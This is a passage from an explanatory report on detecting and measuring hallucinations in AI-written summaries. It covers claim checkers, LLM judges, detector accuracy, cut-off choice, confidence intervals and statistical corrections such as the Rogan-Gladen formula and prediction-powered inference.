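Developers later trained models specifically to check text against a source. The late Simon Hughes led the original development of Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which takes the source and the summary together and returns a single score. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Vectara keeps most details of the model's training confidential, but the data included RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations.

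MiniCheck is a family of checkers whose largest version has 7 billion parameters. According to Seo and colleagues, that version was trained on 14,000 existing entailment examples and 21,000 written by a much larger language model. TrueTeacher was trained on summaries labelled by a larger model, according to *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026). Training on machine-made examples reduces the need for human labelling, but the small model can learn the larger one's mistakes.

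A checker of this kind might give the whole summary of the doctor's note a score of 0.3. That score flags the summary but doesn't show whether the vomiting, the infection or something else caused the low score. Checking the vomiting claim separately gives a score for that claim alone.

### Extracting claims, then classifying them

HalluMeasure, the system by Akbar and colleagues, uses one language model to extract claims from a summary and another to classify them. The instructions for classifying take the model through five steps:

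1. Read the claim.
2. Write one to three sentences of reasoning about how the claim relates to the source.
3. Choose a label: supported, partially supported, contradicted, absent from the source, or impossible to evaluate.
4. If the claim is unsupported, write down the reasoning about the type of error.
5. Choose one of ten types, such as a wrong number or an overgeneralisation.

For the vomiting claim, the reasoning should mention that it was the wife who vomited. Writing the reasoning before the label appears to help. In one test case, the model labelled a claim about the astronaut Chris Hadfield as supported when it had to answer immediately, but correctly as absent when it reasoned first.

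The error types are much less reliable than the basic labels. HalluMeasure's average score across the ten types was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human annotators agreed only moderately on the types.

Checking each claim separately takes more time and input tokens because the model has to process the source again for each claim. It took about 77 seconds and 133,000 input tokens per summary, compared with 40 seconds and 10,000 tokens when the model classified all the claims at once.

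Small error rates also add up when one flagged claim is enough to flag a summary. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it will flag about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of summaries with ten claims that are all supported.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can do the whole check in one step. The evaluator gives a general language model the note, the summary and a labelling rule, and asks for a verdict with reasons. A good judge would flag the vomiting claim and quote the sentence about the wife. The evaluator can change the rule by editing the instructions, whereas a trained checker usually has to be retrained.

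Judges are flexible, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* notes that they need access to a powerful model and cost money for every query. Some other detectors compare several outputs from the same model, which multiplies the computation needed for generation. Others examine the model's internal activity, which is impossible when outsiders can reach the model only through a company's interface.

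### Sensitivity and specificity

A detector can miss a hallucination or flag a clean summary. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

The counts below are for FaithJudge, an LLM judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on FaithBench, the collection of hard summaries.

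| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found an unwanted hallucination | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| People found no hallucination | 27 | 176 | 203 |

- Sensitivity = 322 ÷ 396 = 81.3%
- Specificity = 176 ÷ 203 = 86.7%
- Balanced accuracy = (81.3% + 86.7%) ÷ 2 = 84.0%

Of the 349 summaries that FaithJudge flagged, 92% contained a hallucination. This share, called precision, depends on how common hallucinations are. If FaithJudge had the same sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 ordinary summaries, 50 of which contained hallucinations, it would flag about 41 hallucinated summaries and 126 clean ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

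Some papers treat "supported" as the positive result, so that their true-positive rate is what this section calls specificity.

### Moving the cut-off

A detector that returns a score needs a cut-off. In this invented example, a low score means poor support, and 20 of the 100 summaries contain a hallucination.

| Flag scores below | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Clean summaries flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Total flagged |
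|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 40% | 97.5% | 68.8% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 65% | 91.3% | 78.1% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 33 |

Raising the cut-off catches more hallucinations but causes more false alarms, so the best setting depends on the purpose. A hospital whose staff reread every flagged letter may want 0.7. For estimating the hallucination rate, 0.5 is better, because the seven missed summaries and seven false alarms cancel out and the total is right.

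Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same conflict in real data. They chose a cut-off for the largest MiniCheck model using one system's output, then estimated the error rates of five other systems on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, the estimates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. Choosing the cut-off to match the true error rate reduced this to 1.9 points, while choosing it to maximise balanced accuracy increased it to 14.8.

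A standard cut-off can also make a usable detector look ineffective. Akbar and colleagues tested HHEM on 30 summaries of technology news with a cut-off of 0.5, and its sensitivity was 0.15, compared with 0.85 for HalluMeasure. The published figures imply that 20 of the summaries contained a hallucination. HHEM caught three of these summaries and HalluMeasure caught 17.

Another test, on 1,600 summaries from the SummEval collection, measured the chance that a hallucinated summary gets a worse score than a clean one, which does not depend on a cut-off. The result was 0.77 for HHEM and 0.80 for HalluMeasure. HHEM's earlier sensitivity of 0.15 came from different data, so the cut-off may not explain the whole contrast, but HHEM clearly ranked summaries better than that figure suggests.

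A detector can also leave uncertain cases to people. Goswami and Kurra's detector caught 85% of hallucinations at one cut-off, and 71% of its flags were correct. When it set aside the roughly 10% of summaries it was least certain about, 80% of the remaining flags were correct.

### How FaithJudge uses labelled summaries

FaithJudge gives the judge examples of errors that people have already found in other summaries of the same source. Tamber and colleagues tested the method on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article. The judge assessed one summary at a time and saw the other nine, along with the words that annotators had marked in each, the relevant part of the source and the label.

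For the doctor's note, the judge might receive another summary in which annotators had marked "the patient vomited" and pointed to the sentence about the wife. This example would show where models tend to go wrong with the note and how strictly the annotators applied their rule.

Tamber and colleagues first tested existing detectors on four collections of summaries. AggreFact contains summaries from older models, RAGTruth contains summaries from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the stronger and better-known detectors.

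| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini as judge, whole summary | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge, whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped some detectors and not others. HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, but MiniCheck 7B had a lower average when it checked claims. (FaithBench is also a harsh test for HHEM and GPT-4o, because both helped to select its articles.)

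Labelled examples raised the accuracy of most judges on FaithBench. The middle column gives each model's best result from three sets of instructions without such examples.

| Judge | Without labelled examples | With FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
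| o3-mini (high reasoning setting) | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement was in sensitivity, which rose as the judge was given more examples, while specificity fell slightly. FaithJudge also ranked the ten summarising models more accurately than Vectara's old leaderboard. It ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for the leaderboard.

Tamber and colleagues measured the 15-point gain for o3-mini on clear cases, leaving out summaries that annotators called benign or questionable. When they included these and counted them as hallucinated, FaithJudge scored 77.6%, against 65.2% for the same judge without examples. On ordinary RAGTruth summaries, the gain was smaller, from 80.3% to 84.9%.

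FaithJudge still misses errors. For the Command R, Mistral and Qwen models, it flagged fewer summaries than people had labelled as containing unwanted hallucinations. It also works only on sources for which people have already labelled several summaries, so a hospital could use it on a fixed set of test letters but not on each new letter. The labelled summaries come from ten older models, and newer models may make mistakes that none of these summaries contain.

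The FaithJudge rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o, quoted in the previous section, combines two sets of summaries with answers to questions and descriptions written from business data. The judge flagged 29 of the 72 summaries of FaithBench articles (40%) and 15 of the 150 summaries of RAGTruth articles (10%).

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two detectors with similar balanced accuracy can give different hallucination rates. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims with human labels. On one collection of interview summaries, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the largest MiniCheck model underestimated the error rate of every summarisation system, while the two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it.

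The errors in the estimates were larger when Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries instead of individual claims. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate for one system was 12.9 percentage points too low when they counted claims, and its worst estimate when they counted summaries was 29.8 points too low.

Detectors often flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and the largest MiniCheck model had similar average accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%), but on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either detector were flagged by both. A developer who looked only at one detector's flags would see only some of what was going wrong.

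Some apparent detector errors are errors in the human labels. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general language models and MiniCheck 7B on 1,749 claims from 14 datasets. They used other models to find doubtful-looking labels and checked 344 by hand. The label was wrong in 117 cases, 159 cases were ambiguous, and the models were mistaken in 68. One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

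Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine detectors. Seo and colleagues warn that the share of wrong labels may differ in the full datasets, because they had filtered the examples first.

Most of the judges in these comparisons date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' labels. Qwen3-32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. Even at a 10% error rate, a judge has only a 59% chance of labelling every sentence in a five-sentence summary correctly, if errors are independent.

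### Long sources and copied wording

Some detectors can read only a short text at a time, so they must split a long source into pieces. A claim that draws on two distant paragraphs can then look unsupported, because no single piece contains all the evidence. Goswami and Kurra's detector, which reads 320 tokens at a time, has this weakness.

Godbole and Jia measured the effect of splitting sources by giving MiniCheck 7B the same sources whole and in 500-token pieces. Splitting made it accept 6% fewer claims on average. When a claim's wording came from more than one piece, splitting changed over 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction were always below 5%.

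Detectors also rely too much on shared wording. Godbole and Jia found that, in summaries, detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely matched the source's wording, and often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. The claim that the patient has been vomiting is an example of the first problem, since three of its words come from the note. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that reliance on shared words was the most common error on LLM-AggreFact, affecting 5.3% of all examples, followed by failure to combine separate pieces of evidence, at 4.6%.

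This bias can distort comparisons between models. A model that copies heavily will trigger fewer false alarms than one that rephrases, even if both are equally faithful.

### Subtle inference and numbers

Small checkers do well when a single passage is enough to check a claim, and worse when they have to combine facts. Seo and colleagues compared them with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which was given nine worked examples in its instructions. They report macro F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed errors and false alarms. Hover contains claims that require several facts to check, and CoverBench includes financial tables and other complex formats.

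| Detector | LLM-AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

Seo and colleagues trained their own checker, ClearCheck, partly on artificial claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, which raised its score on Hover from 75.6 to 81.0. So MiniCheck's weakness seems to come partly from its training, not only its size.

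How much a checker should infer from the source also depends on the subject. On scientific claims, *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* found that 41% of errors occurred because the checker was too cautious and rejected claims unless the source stated every part of them. Another 33% involved negation or time.

There is less evidence about numbers in summaries. On a test derived from school mathematics problems, 43% of the errors were mistakes in arithmetic, but few summaries require that much calculation. Rounding is a more likely problem. About 10% of Seo and colleagues' ambiguous cases concerned numbers, such as 1000.3 in the source and 1000 in the claim. Akbar and colleagues' test set contained only one error that annotators classed as a wrong number, so it provides almost no evidence of how well HalluMeasure finds such errors. A hospital would need to test doses and dates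 separately.

### Strict judges, lenient judges and family loyalty

Tamber and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own output, the risk mentioned earlier for FACTS Grounding. They had three models judge 511 responses from each of the three, including both summaries and answers to questions. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Author of the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
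|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

None of the three judges ranked itself first. Gemini ranked o3-mini just ahead of itself, while o3-mini and Llama both ranked Gemini first. Three models are too few to rule out that judges favour their own family, but differences in the judges' strictness had a much larger effect. The hallucination rate for o3-mini's responses was 5.7% when judged by Gemini, 12.5% when judged by o3-mini itself and 18.4% when judged by Llama.

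Newer judges can disagree even more. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries, written by a small model. GPT-5.2 flagged none as hallucinated, while Claude flagged 25.5%. Five annotators then checked 200 of the summaries without knowing the verdicts. They confirmed 93% of the verdicts on which the judges had agreed. In the disputed cases, GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high scores to summaries with minor factual errors.

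Combining several judges helps only sometimes. On RAGTruth summaries, Tamber and colleagues got 88.0% balanced accuracy from a majority vote of three judges, compared with 84.9% for the best single judge. In their main FaithBench test, o3-mini alone did better than a vote that included it.

### Changes to the instructions or the model

A judge model's accuracy depends on its instructions. Qwen 2.5 72B had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% on TofuEval with the instructions from FACTS Grounding and 83.4% with another set. Llama 3.3 70B did better on FaithBench with the FACTS instructions, at 66.6% against 58.8%. No set of instructions was best for every model and dataset.

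Adding worked examples to the prompt usually helps. In Seo and colleagues' tests, nine examples raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 78.1 to 84.8. But the effect of changing a prompt is hard to predict. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested how well language models mark errors in summaries. A prompt that told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of correct marking led them to mark more errors. None of the models matched the annotations as well as two groups of people matched each other.

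Updating a detector can change its accuracy, so a model's measured hallucination rate could change even if its summaries stay the same. On whole summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open had higher balanced accuracy than HHEM-1.0-Open on TofuEval (69.4% compared with 56.5%) but lower balanced accuracy on AggreFact (76.6% compared with 78.9%).

An evaluator who uses a commercial judge may not know when it has been updated. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with the commercial models it tested. The researchers recorded the model names and the month, May 2026, but a name such as "gpt-4o" does not identify an exact version. They ran their judge on their own server. An evaluator who does this with a downloaded model can keep the same version for as long as necessary.

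### Validating a detector on the test output

Published accuracy figures do not show how well a detector will work on a particular set of documents. Godbole and Jia advise checking it by hand on each new kind of text and on every system in the comparison. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the detector on all the summaries with its instructions, version and cut-off fixed.
2. Draw a random sample of summaries from each model that the test compares.
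3. Remove the models' names and the detector's verdicts.
4. Have people label the sample with the rule that the detector is supposed to follow.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

The sample should come from the real test output rather than artificial errors, which may be easier to find. The judge should also not know which model wrote a summary. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* gave its judge only the source, the claim under test and the output.

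Hallucinations may be too rare for a small random sample to contain many. If 7% of the hospital's 882 summaries contain hallucinations, a sample of 200 will include about 14 of them, and the software's measured sensitivity will fall by about 7 percentage points for each one it misses. The evaluator can sample flagged and unflagged summaries at different rates, as long as they choose randomly within each group and account for the different rates in the calculation.

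Suppose the detector flags 90 of the 882 summaries. People label all 90 and a random quarter of the other 792, in mixed order so that they cannot tell which ones the detector flagged.

| | Summaries | Labelled | Hallucinated among those labelled | Estimated total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 792 | 198 | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The detector's estimated sensitivity is 50 ÷ 62 = 81%. It flagged 40 of the roughly 820 clean summaries, so its specificity is 780 ÷ 820 = 95%. The sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on only three missed hallucinations. If people had found six, the estimate would have been 50 ÷ 74 = 68%. Labelling only the flagged summaries would have revealed none of the hallucinations the detector missed.

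Estimating a detector's error rates separately for each model matters because the rates can differ. In a hypothetical comparison, two models each write 1,000 summaries, and each model hallucinates in 100 of them. The detector wrongly flags more of the second model's clean summaries because that model rephrases the source more.

| | Model that copies | Model that rephrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
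| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Hallucinated summaries flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Clean summaries flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Measured hallucination rate | 12.5% | 21.5% |

Two summarisation models can be equally faithful, but the second will appear much worse if the software wrongly flags more of its supported claims. An average specificity (the share of supported claims the software correctly leaves unflagged) of 90% across both models would hide this difference. Estimating specificity separately for each model lets the evaluator correct each model's measured rate of unsupported claims.

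In Godbole and Jia's data on recent news articles, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the error rate was off by 7.3 percentage points for small models and 0.8 for large ones. Across eight datasets, it misjudged 26% of pairs of systems, either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that they did show. It never reversed the direction of a significant difference.

When the detector disagrees with a human label, a second person should recheck the label, since it may be wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the detector's score but never lower it, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. The second person should therefore also recheck a random sample of cases where the detector and the label agreed.

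If the evaluator uses the labels to choose a cut-off or improve the instructions, the final estimates of the detector's performance have to come from a fresh labelled sample. Otherwise the detector will look better than it is. The evaluator can also keep that sample to test an updated detector before using its results.

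## Calculating frequency

Once every claim has a label, the evaluator can calculate three basic rates.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per summary | Summaries with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all summaries | How likely is a summary to contain a hallucination? |
| Per claim | Unsupported claims ÷ all claims | How likely is any one statement to be unsupported? |
| Per 100 words | 100 × unsupported claims ÷ total words | How many hallucinations will a reader meet in a given amount of text? |

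A hospital that wants to know how many patients' summaries would contain an error needs the rate per summary. If its staff copy single facts from summaries into a database, the rate per claim is more useful. The rate per 100 words takes the least work to measure, because labellers only have to mark the errors and not count the supported claims, but wordier sentences can lower it even when the number of errors stays the same.

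The rate per claim can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one summary has five claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 20 claims, all supported. Pooling the claims gives 1 ÷ 25 = 4%. Averaging the two summaries' rates gives (20% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 10%, which is higher because the short summary counts as much as the long one. The rest of this section uses the pooled rate.

Some published scores are not calculated in any of these ways. In their study of Arabic summaries, Alansari and Luqman calculate a "hallucination density", which measures errors relative to the number of facts in a summary to avoid penalising wordy models. Their main score adds up the rates of several types of error. Because a single summary can contain more than one type, this total is not a share and can exceed 1. The model Fanar, for example, scored 1.215 for factual errors in its summaries.

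### From claims to summaries

If errors are independent, the earlier calculation for longer summaries links the rate per claim, *p*, to the rate per summary for summaries of *n* claims:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 2%, a summary with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 30 has a 45% chance. So a developer who reports that 2% of claims are unsupported and a critic who reports that 45% of summaries contain a hallucination could be describing the same summaries.

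Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula is a poor substitute for counting. One reason is that some documents are harder than others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this point about reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, where a model will probably do better on the easier passages. Another reason is that one misreading can produce several unsupported claims. A model that attributes the wife's vomiting to the patient may also list vomiting among the reasons for the patient's review.

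Suppose that a tenth of the documents are hard, that 20% of the claims in their summaries are unsupported, and that the other summaries contain no errors. The rate per claim is still 2% overall. But with 10 claims per summary, only about 9% of summaries contain a hallucination (0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰)), about half of what the formula gives when the 2% rate is spread evenly across all summaries.

### Two systems that change places

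In this invented example, systems A and B each summarise the same 100 documents once. Every summary contains 10 claims, but A's summaries average 125 words and B's average 200.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 20 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Summaries with at least one | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| **Rate per summary** | **20%** | **8%** |
| **Rate per claim** | **2%** | **3%** |
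| Rate per 100 words | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Rate per summary if errors were independent | 18% | 26% |

A makes fewer errors per claim, but a smaller share of B's summaries contain errors. A's errors are spread out, one to a summary, so the formula comes close to its real rate per summary. B's 30 errors are concentrated in eight summaries, nearly four in each, so the formula overstates its rate by a factor of three. B also has slightly fewer errors per 100 words, but only because it uses more words to make the same number of claims.

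If a nurse has to correct every faulty summary, B creates less work, with eight summaries to fix instead of 20, but if software extracts every claim into a patient database, A creates fewer wrong entries. An evaluator who knows how people will use the summaries can choose the main rate before the test, and should publish the other too.

### How far chance could move the rates

A different 100 documents would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if someone repeated the test many times with fresh documents, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share of summaries, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *p̂* for the observed share, *n* for the number of summaries and *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

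(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives 13% to 29% for A and 4% to 15% for B.

The more familiar interval, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly for rare events. If a system had no hallucinations in 100 summaries, this interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the system never hallucinates. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 3.7%.

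Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 test items, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found the familiar interval unreliable. The Wilson interval usually contained the true value between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time, though this fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 items.

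Claims need different treatment, because the Wilson formula assumes independent observations and the claims in one summary are related. Treating B's 1,000 claims as independent gives an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, which is too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole documents:

1. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
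2. Take all the claims in their summaries and calculate the rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If six of B's faulty summaries have four unsupported claims and two have three, B's interval is roughly 1% to 5%, nearly twice as wide as before. A's interval is roughly 1% to 3%. The test has therefore not shown that A is better than B when errors are counted by claim.

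Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, is less reliable on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for tests with fewer than 100 items, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it too produces intervals that are too narrow. All of B's errors come from eight documents, so the ends of its interval are approximate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group of related items its own error rate, though the model takes more work to set up.

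The same problem arises when a test includes several summaries of each document. The invented hospital test produced 882 summaries from 300 letters, and 62 of them (7.0%) contained a hallucination. If all 882 were independent, the interval would be 5.5% to 8.9%. If the three summaries of a letter were always all clean or all faulty, the test would in effect contain only about 300 observations, and the interval would be 4.6% to 10.5%. Resampling letters, with all their summaries, gives an interval whose width is between those two.

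Ignoring such groups can make intervals much too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games repeatedly under the same conditions, and resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide. Summaries may cluster less than that, but an evaluator can only find out by resampling them in groups too.

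### Comparing systems on the same documents

The intervals for A (13% to 29%) and B (4% to 15%) overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of whether the difference between the systems could be due to chance. A better test is whether the interval for the difference excludes zero. The difference is 12 percentage points, and if A and B had summarised separate sets of documents, its interval would run from about 2.5 to 21.5 points, which excludes zero.

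Because both systems summarised the same documents, the evaluator can do better by comparing them document by document.

| | B's summary has a hallucination | B's summary is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **A's summary has a hallucination** | 6 documents | 14 documents |
| **A's summary is clean** | 2 documents | 78 documents |

The systems both succeeded or both failed on 84 documents, which therefore favour neither. Of the other 16, A failed on 14 and B on two. If the systems were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. The interval for the difference also narrows to between 4.5 and 19.5 points.

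Pairing two systems' results by document helps because some documents are difficult for every system, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Arawjo recommends pairing as the default for comparing AI systems. It requires the results for each document, which a published table of overall rates doesn't include.

A leaderboard also needs an adjustment for the number of comparisons. If ten systems are equally reliable, testing all 45 pairs with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about two false differences on average. The evaluator should widen the intervals to account for this, or report systems as tied when the data cannot distinguish them.

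### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

So far, the counts have assumed correct labels. When software supplies the labels, the observed rate mixes real hallucinations with false alarms. If *h* is the true share of summaries with a hallucination, the detector flags

*h* × sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *h* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

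Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. (They count a correct response as the positive result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.93. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.73 = 6.8%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 68 contain a hallucination. The detector flags 55 of those and 65 clean ones, for the observed total of 120.

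An uncorrected rate is accurate only when missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out. This happens when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 26% for this detector. The detector overstates rates below 26% and understates rates above it. Current models usually hallucinate in far fewer than a quarter of ordinary summaries, so a detector like this one would overstate the rate for most models.

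### Why the correction is unstable at low rates

With the same observed 12%, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the result.

| Specificity | Corrected rate (sensitivity 0.80) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.93 | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.85 | −4.6% |

At a specificity of 0.88, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and at 0.85 they would produce more flags than were observed, making the estimated hallucination rate negative. A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong, whether by chance or because the detector behaves differently on these summaries.

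The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate. When hallucinations are rare, these two rates are close together, so a small error in either is large compared with their difference. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the numerator.

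Evaluators rarely know specificity precisely enough to correct the rate reliably. Suppose people check 200 clean summaries and find the detector passed 186 (93%). The Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 88.6% to 95.8%. With those two values, the formula gives corrected rates of 0.9% and 10.3%.

Lee and colleagues derive an interval that takes all three sources of uncertainty into account. Leaving aside some small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

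[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] ÷ *J*²,

where *o* is the observed rate in *n* summaries, *h* is the corrected rate, *sp* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ clean summaries, and *se* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ hallucinated ones. When *h* is low, (1 − *h*)² is close to 1 and *h*² is close to 0, so uncertainty about specificity usually matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of a low rate should therefore have people check more clean summaries. Running the detector on more summaries reduces only the first term.

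### Combining human and machine labels

People have to label some summaries before anyone can correct the detector. Those labels alone give an estimate of the hallucination rate, which may be better than the corrected detector's estimate.

In this invented example, a detector checks 1,000 summaries and flags 120 as containing a hallucination. People label another 215, drawn at random from the same output, and find hallucinations in 15. The detector flags 12 of those 15 (sensitivity 0.80) and wrongly flags 14 of the other 200 (specificity 0.93).

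| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 12.0% | 10.1% to 14.2% |
| Detector with the correction formula | 6.8% | 1.1% to 13.2% |
| Human labels alone | 7.0% | 4.3% to 11.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.9% | 2.7% to 11.1% |
| PPI++ | 6.9% | 4.0% to 9.9% |

Using the detector alone gives the narrowest interval and the worst estimate. The interval accounts for the limited number of summaries but not for the detector's mistakes, so labelling more summaries with the detector would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few particular values.

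Correcting for the detector's errors gives a reasonable estimate, but the interval is almost twice as wide as the one from human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if the detector labels a very large test set and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is better than human labels alone only when the true hallucination rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. For a summarisation model that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries, even the 95% detector would be less useful than counting the errors people found.

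Real judges often don't meet this standard. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined did better than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the standard on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not use sensitivity or specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for LLM judges, which is the detector's rate on the large set minus the difference between the detector's rate and the human rate on the labelled sample. Here the detector flagged 26 of the 215 in the labelled sample (12.1%) and people flagged 15 (7.0%), a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The detector's rate on the large set was 12.0%, so the estimate is 12.0% − 5.1% = 6.9%.

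PPI++ refines this by deciding how much weight the detector deserves:

estimate = human rate + λ × (detector's rate on the large set − detector's rate on the labelled sample).

When λ is 1, the method is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, only the human labels count. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the interval narrowest, about 0.37 here. A poor detector gets a weight near zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the human labels and does not become wildly unstable. In this example, the 1,000 machine labels improve precision about as much as 80 more human labels would.

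Arawjo suggests judging a detector by the squared correlation between its labels and people's. A detector is worth using if it scores 0.4 or more, and too poor to use if it scores below 0.2. The detector in the example scores 0.33, which fits its modest contribution. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

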